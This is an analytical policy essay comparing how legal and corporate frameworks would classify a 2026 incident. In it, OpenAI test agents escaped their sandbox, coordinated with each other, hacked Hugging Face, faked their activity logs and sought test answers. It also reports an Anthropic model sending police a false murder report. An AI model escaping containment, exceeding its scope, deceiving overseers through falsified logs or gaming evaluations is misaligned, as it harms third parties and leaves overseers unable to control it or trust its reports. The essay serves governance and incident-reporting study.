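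In OpenAI's defence, Astra was not graded Critical until 1 September, and by then the company had defined new security requirements and tested its safeguards. But OpenAI says it has sometimes treated "cannot rule out" as crossing the threshold. If that counts here, a strict reading required a complete halt from 7 August until the new standards existed. OpenAI more clearly fell short by not making the update it had said it expected to make. This did not break a commitment, since OpenAI had stated only an expectation, but it left outsiders with no published Critical standard against which to check the safeguards.

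### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* calls this a rewrite, prompted by models approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the end of November 2026, though it has described practices that the new version may contain. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Ideally these would be "safety cases", evidence-based arguments like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this.

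Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divided a model's life cycle into research, internal use and external release, with a safety review between stages. It also said frontier models should be trained without live internet access. By then, OpenAI had held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's standards.

If the rewrite follows these practices, the main change will be in when the rules apply. The 2025 version focuses on release, with extra rules for development at the Critical level. The newer practices apply to training, whatever grade the model eventually gets. This makes sense because a model can do damage during a test before anyone has graded it.

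### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has approached loss of control differently. In February 2025 it added two exploratory levels for "instrumental reasoning" to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation and can hide its actions well enough that, without extra safeguards such as automatic monitoring of its reasoning, the company cannot rule out that it could undermine human control. At the second level, which is very similar to OpenAI's Tier 3, the company cannot rule this out even with monitoring. A September 2025 update to the framework added procedures for misalignment in models that could greatly speed up AI research.

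Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had no separate threshold for loss of control in 2025. Instead, it required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" once a model could automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. The case had to identify the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them. The company has since rewritten the policy.

In these 2025 versions, Google DeepMind tried to identify the point at which a model could escape notice, while Anthropic used general research ability as a warning sign. Research ability is easier to measure because it shows in ordinary work that a model has no reason to hide. But a model could be good at deceiving people and poor at research, in which case Anthropic's trigger might come too late.

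### Ability as a stand-in for harm

The main criticism of all these frameworks is that they measure what a model can do, while the public cares about harm. A test can show that Astra can break into a browser, but not how many people an attack would hurt, which depends on who uses the model, what they attack and how quickly the victims recover. OpenAI defines severe harm by the number of deaths and the dollar value of the damage, but uses neither measure in its capability thresholds. Only the company's account of how a capability would lead to harm connects the thresholds to that definition.

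*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post from April 2025, praised the new version for its clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, but called the thresholds worrying, especially for cybersecurity. It also argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally do not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

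The design of OpenAI's framework answers part of this criticism. There are no accident statistics for harms that have never happened, so a company that waited for them would act too late. The framework also assesses safeguards separately from ability, so a very capable model can still pose an acceptable risk. These are good reasons to use ability as a trigger for precautions, but they don't justify treating two models with the same grade as equally dangerous, since a Critical model open to millions of people creates different risks from one confined to a laboratory.

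### Who checks the grade

OpenAI writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests, appoints the committee that reviews those tests, and decides whether to release the model. It also earns money from the release. The board can overrule the decision, but it is also part of the company.

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors may get access to unfinished models, source code, training data and staff, depending on what each assessment needs. The same week, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general accused it of putting growth and rapid development above safety.

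Apollo's part is directly relevant to the loss-of-control tiers. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four claims, including that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert its controls. If Apollo found this claim false, that would suggest a model had an important feature of Tier 3. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

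In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the agreements fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic's promise of evaluators with employee-level access. The first assessments also focus on whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work. They could expose a weak safeguard, but OpenAI would still set the threshold between High and Critical.

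Common thresholds would reduce that freedom. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. If several companies had to use the same tests and thresholds, outsiders could compare their grades and more easily spot a company that relaxed its standards.

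## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 under each scheme

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. They did this without being told to, and no one was injured. Few people dispute these basic facts, but officials, lawyers and safety experts have since disagreed about how to classify the event, mostly because they define the categories differently.

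### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released, and a research model for internal use only. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it ran the models with reduced safeguards to estimate their full ability. KQED points out that the models had instructions to hack, but none to leave the test or break into another company's servers.

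OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the main dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents, which it was not supposed to contact |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an internal service fails, then resumes testing |
| From 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
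| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices unusual activity in its own systems and connects it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

METR, a research organisation that OpenAI asked to investigate, found that about 1,200 agents discovered an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local. OpenAI says the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also used four accounts on other companies' services. There appears to be no public estimate of the financial cost.

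The agents were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The intrusion did not improve their scores.

Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own systems. The agents had meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's network, where they gained full control of a group of research computers. OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 19 July and later locked away the research model's weights.

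Outsiders know more about what the agents did than about what OpenAI did. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July. Mission Local gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes May, when the first warning signs appeared, and the investigators also agreed not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

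### The verdicts

The table gives the likely classification under each scheme. Only California has issued an official ruling. "Wording" in the last column means that the classification comes from applying the scheme's definition to the published facts, without an official ruling.

| Scheme | Classification | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not reportable | Official |
| EU AI Act | Disputed | No published ruling |
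| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | "Critical", according to critics | Outside experts; OpenAI has not confirmed it |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Reportable | Wording |
| OECD | AI incident, probably not a serious one | Wording |
| Apollo's three degrees | Deviation | Wording |
| EU code's definition of loss of control | Yes | Wording |
| 2025 safety report's definition | Probably not | Wording |
| 2026 safety report's definition | No | Wording |
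| Hawley-Blumenthal bill's definition | Yes | Wording |
| Aviation, medicine, cars and banking | No grade | Wording |

### California

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He was clearly right about most of the law's categories. The agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the ways a catastrophic risk can arise under the law, but the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion. The event was also not reportable as a loss of control, because nobody was hurt.

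Snow's verdict is weaker on deception, which can be reportable even if nobody is hurt. He gave it 16 days before METR published its report. According to Mission Local's account of METR's findings, the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. The law excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but that exclusion arguably doesn't apply here because OpenAI designed the test to provoke attacks on software.

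Someone would still have to show that the faked logs materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which is a matter of judgement. The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Senator Wiener, who was running for Congress at the time, said that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. That is plausible, because the bill's "safety incidents" did not have to hurt anybody. Officials would still have faced a similar question, however, since an incident had to increase the risk of a critical harm. His stronger point may be that SB 1047 required annual outside audits, whereas METR could investigate only with OpenAI's permission and on its terms.

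Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked for California's SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation. They would look for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. The July intrusion closely fits that description, but an agent that damaged a company's machines without accessing confidential information might not.

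The state has also acted without using SB 53's categories. On 16 November the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta rejects the image of "rogue AI systems run amok" and blames a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety. He is describing what Hendrycks and colleagues call an organizational risk, though the same facts would also fit their rogue AI category. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

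### The European Union

OpenAI told the European Commission about the intrusion before it told the public. TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI* quotes an EU official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had a similar incident, had each informed Brussels "bilaterally". The official added that the Commission had not yet decided whether it needed a more formal follow-up.

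OpenAI may have given this notice to meet its duty to report serious incidents under Article 55 of the AI Act, but Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article, describes the documents as voluntary disclosures. They did not satisfy the AI Office, which sent both companies formal requests for information. These requests do not amount to a finding that the intrusion was a serious incident. By mid-October the Office was asking about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

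The intrusion does not clearly meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. It killed nobody and caused no irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It might qualify as serious harm to property or, if the agents reached personal data, as a breach of the obligations that protect fundamental rights. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined.

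The code of practice fits better because it gives serious cybersecurity breaches their own five-day deadline. If that period began on 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face, it ended on 25 July. OpenAI had informed the Commission by then, though an informal message may not have contained everything the code requires.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the EU AI Act applies at all. They have reason for doubt because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model that drove most of the attack. But OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, and agents running on that model also copied data from Hugging Face. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that the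 July intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If the exemption is read broadly, a developer could have to report one model's role in an attack but not the role of another model that did more damage.

Whether OpenAI filed a report is a poor guide to how serious an event was. It filed an incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents took over in the spring and used to exchange messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but nobody has confirmed a formal report on the break-in at Hugging Face. The Commission also knew about an event involving a software service called RubyGems, but had received no formal report on it when Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* appeared.

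### OpenAI's "Critical" level

*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) quoted three experts four days after OpenAI's disclosure. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said it looked "awfully like" the research model met the Critical criteria for cybersecurity. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, said a plain reading suggested the same. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold works.

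OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the grade. On 28 July it said that its safety committees would consider the matter under the Preparedness Framework after its review. It later announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first Critical model, implying that neither model in the July attack had reached that level.

Both sides have a reasonable case. The attack affected only a few organisations, which may be too few for the part of the threshold about "many" critical systems. Johnson himself noted that the framework refers to flaws of "all severity levels", which the attack may not have demonstrated. The agents' conduct fits the part about new kinds of attack better, since they chose the target and planned the attack themselves.

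The framework also grades a model, but hundreds of agents carried out the attack. OpenAI says the agents may have achieved far more by pooling their discoveries and computing power than any one of them could have alone. Testing a single agent could therefore produce a lower grade than the group deserved. This is a bigger problem for outsiders trying to judge the July attack than for OpenAI when it grades its next model, because OpenAI can change its tests to let agents cooperate.

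### Severity and loss of control

Under the OECD's terms, the intrusion was an AI incident because it caused actual harm. Hugging Face lost control of private data and had to repair its systems. The intrusion was probably not a serious incident, unless the harm to Hugging Face's property was greater than reported. The agents had already reached the internet in late May, but there was no known harm to anybody outside OpenAI, so the event was then only an AI hazard. It remained one for more than six weeks.

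On Apollo's scale, the degree of loss of control depends on cost. Even if the intrusion cost $100 million, it would score about 54, well below the 62 at which a bounded loss of control begins. It would therefore be a deviation, the same degree as a coding agent deleting one database. That classification doesn't reflect how many agents took part or how long their developer failed to notice them.

The definitions of loss of control divide over how hard it was to stop the agents:

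- **EU code**: met, because OpenAI could not reliably direct the models.
- **2025 safety report**: probably not met, because OpenAI had a clear path to regaining control. It could end the tests, and began doing so on the day it noticed the activity.
- **2026 safety report**: not met, because stopping the tests was neither impossible nor extremely costly.
- **Hawley-Blumenthal bill**: met, because the agents went beyond their intended scope.

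Whether OpenAI lost control under the 2025 wording is arguable. For about a week, it had a way to stop the agents but did not know it needed one. If "clear path" means a path that somebody could take, OpenAI never fully lost control, but if the path has to be clear to the people in charge, it lost control and did not regain it until 19 July.

The 2026 report also distinguishes active from passive loss of control, and the intrusion was active. The agents could get around controls, tended to do so, and were in a test environment that gave them the opportunity. Gruetzemacher's classes also point to a lesser event, because nobody had to restrict critical infrastructure. His term for partial failures, "sub-LOC", probably fits best.

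### Why no sector scheme applies

The research model had no customer and was not part of any product, so aviation, medical and car regulators had nothing to grade. The banking guidance doesn't apply either, because neither company is a bank.

If the agents had instead broken into a hospital and changed the settings on its infusion pumps, medical regulators would have investigated the pumps and the hospital's security. But they would have had no grade for the model that attacked the hospital, because nobody had offered it for medical use.

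General laws on cyberattacks do apply, at least to the victim. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* explains that British and EU rules on personal data breaches are unchanged when the attacker is an AI system. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. It is less clear who is legally responsible for the attack, because computer misuse offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended. The victim may therefore have a clearer duty to report than the company whose models carried out the attack.

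### Whether near misses should count

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on signs that its models were breaking out of their tests. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled the failure on 5 July did not realise what the board was for.

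A reporting duty might have helped. A bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June would require reports within seven days, including when a model tries to evade human oversight, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Under such a deadline, a report on the events of late May would have reached officials in early June, about five weeks before the break-in. But the duty would have worked only if the team had recognised what it saw and officials had enough expertise to see the danger. The more certain benefit is that a company that has to report unauthorised internet access must make sure somebody senior hears about it.

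Aviation has long collected reports of this kind. NASA runs a confidential system in which pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe mistakes and close calls. Because NASA is not the regulator, a pilot can report an error without giving the FAA evidence to use against them. The FAA also generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

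The nuclear industry grades near misses and disasters on the same seven-level scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. An event that releases no radiation can still reach Level 3 if no safety barriers remain, because the grade also reflects how close the plant came to an accident. An AI version could count the controls that failed. In the July intrusion, agents got past the controls meant to keep them apart and off the internet, OpenAI's monitoring did not stop them, and the barrier that finally worked belonged to the victim, Hugging Face. Counting those failures would justify a much higher grade than the cost alone would.

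Counting barriers is harder for AI than for a reactor, whose engineers design each barrier in advance. OpenAI might describe the same safeguards as three barriers or ten. Regulators would need a standard list to compare companies' grades.

Vague definitions also weaken escalation criteria of the kind that Gomez and colleagues proposed for international incidents. In an April 2026 stress test of such criteria, the definitions were weakest for manipulation, psychological harm and loss of control. The July intrusion would not meet a criterion based on deaths, so a government would have had to rely largely on the weak definition of loss of control to justify a warning. For events like this, it may be easier to agree on observable facts, such as whether an agent entered systems in another country without permission.

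### The federal reporting process

On 10 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report runaway agents to federal authorities immediately or face consequences, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, citing Axios through the Anadolu news agency, describes reporting as a national security duty but says nobody has specified how the government will check compliance or what the penalties are.

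Six days later, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the practices include notifying the government but are voluntary. Companies are also under an order that has no published procedure, so these voluntary practices are the only procedure they have.

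According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Neither definition requires an injury or a minimum cost. The July intrusion would clearly be a control incident, and the unauthorised internet access in May might already have been one.

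The word "uninstructed" could be hard to apply to the July intrusion because OpenAI's agents also took directions from each other. The agencies exclude actions directed by the operator or by a hostile outsider, for example through commands hidden in a web page. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused, and then another told it to go ahead. If the second agent counted as a hostile source, the first agent's later actions would fall outside the definition. The group's actions would still meet it because no person had directed the group to attack Hugging Face.

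Some of the events companies have disclosed are much smaller. UA.News reports that an Anthropic test model submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. Officials processed none of them, and the model did not compromise the department's systems. TRT Haber describes a more worrying case, in which an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police an invented report of a murder and the company waited more than two months to tell them. Nobody appears to have been hurt, but such a report could send armed officers to someone's home.

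#### The case against broad reporting

Important reports could get lost among trivial ones. Suppose a developer runs two million agent tests a month and one in 10,000 involves an attempt to bypass a control. If every attempt had to be reported, that developer alone would file 200 reports a month. If three of them needed urgent attention, an office with a small staff might well find them too late.

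Companies may also look less carefully for problems if each discovery can lead to punishment. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026), Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia's business school says the worst outcome would be for companies to hide weaknesses for fear of penalties or unnecessary shutdowns. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than a careless one, so a simple count could make the safer company look worse. Reports can also describe unfixed security flaws, which makes a government database of these reports a target for attackers.

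These objections are stronger against reports that are public and can lead to punishment than against confidential ones. Aviation addressed them by protecting people who report promptly, and the EU has taken a small step in that direction. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a report made on the Commission's form for general-purpose models is not an admission of wrongdoing. But protection from fines might not be enough to persuade an AI company to report, because it has more to lose than a pilot. A report could affect its share price or delay a product.

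Leaving the choice to companies also has a drawback. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out. OpenAI says the industry has no established standard for disclosing unintended behaviour, according to PYMNTS. In November, ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reported that participants in a NIST workshop had discussed the need for consistent terms for classifying incidents and common formats for reporting them.

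A sensible compromise would be for companies to report within days when an agent enters someone else's systems or avoids being shut down, and to report smaller near misses in a confidential summary every three months. California already collects large developers' risk summaries on roughly that schedule, so it would not need a new system.
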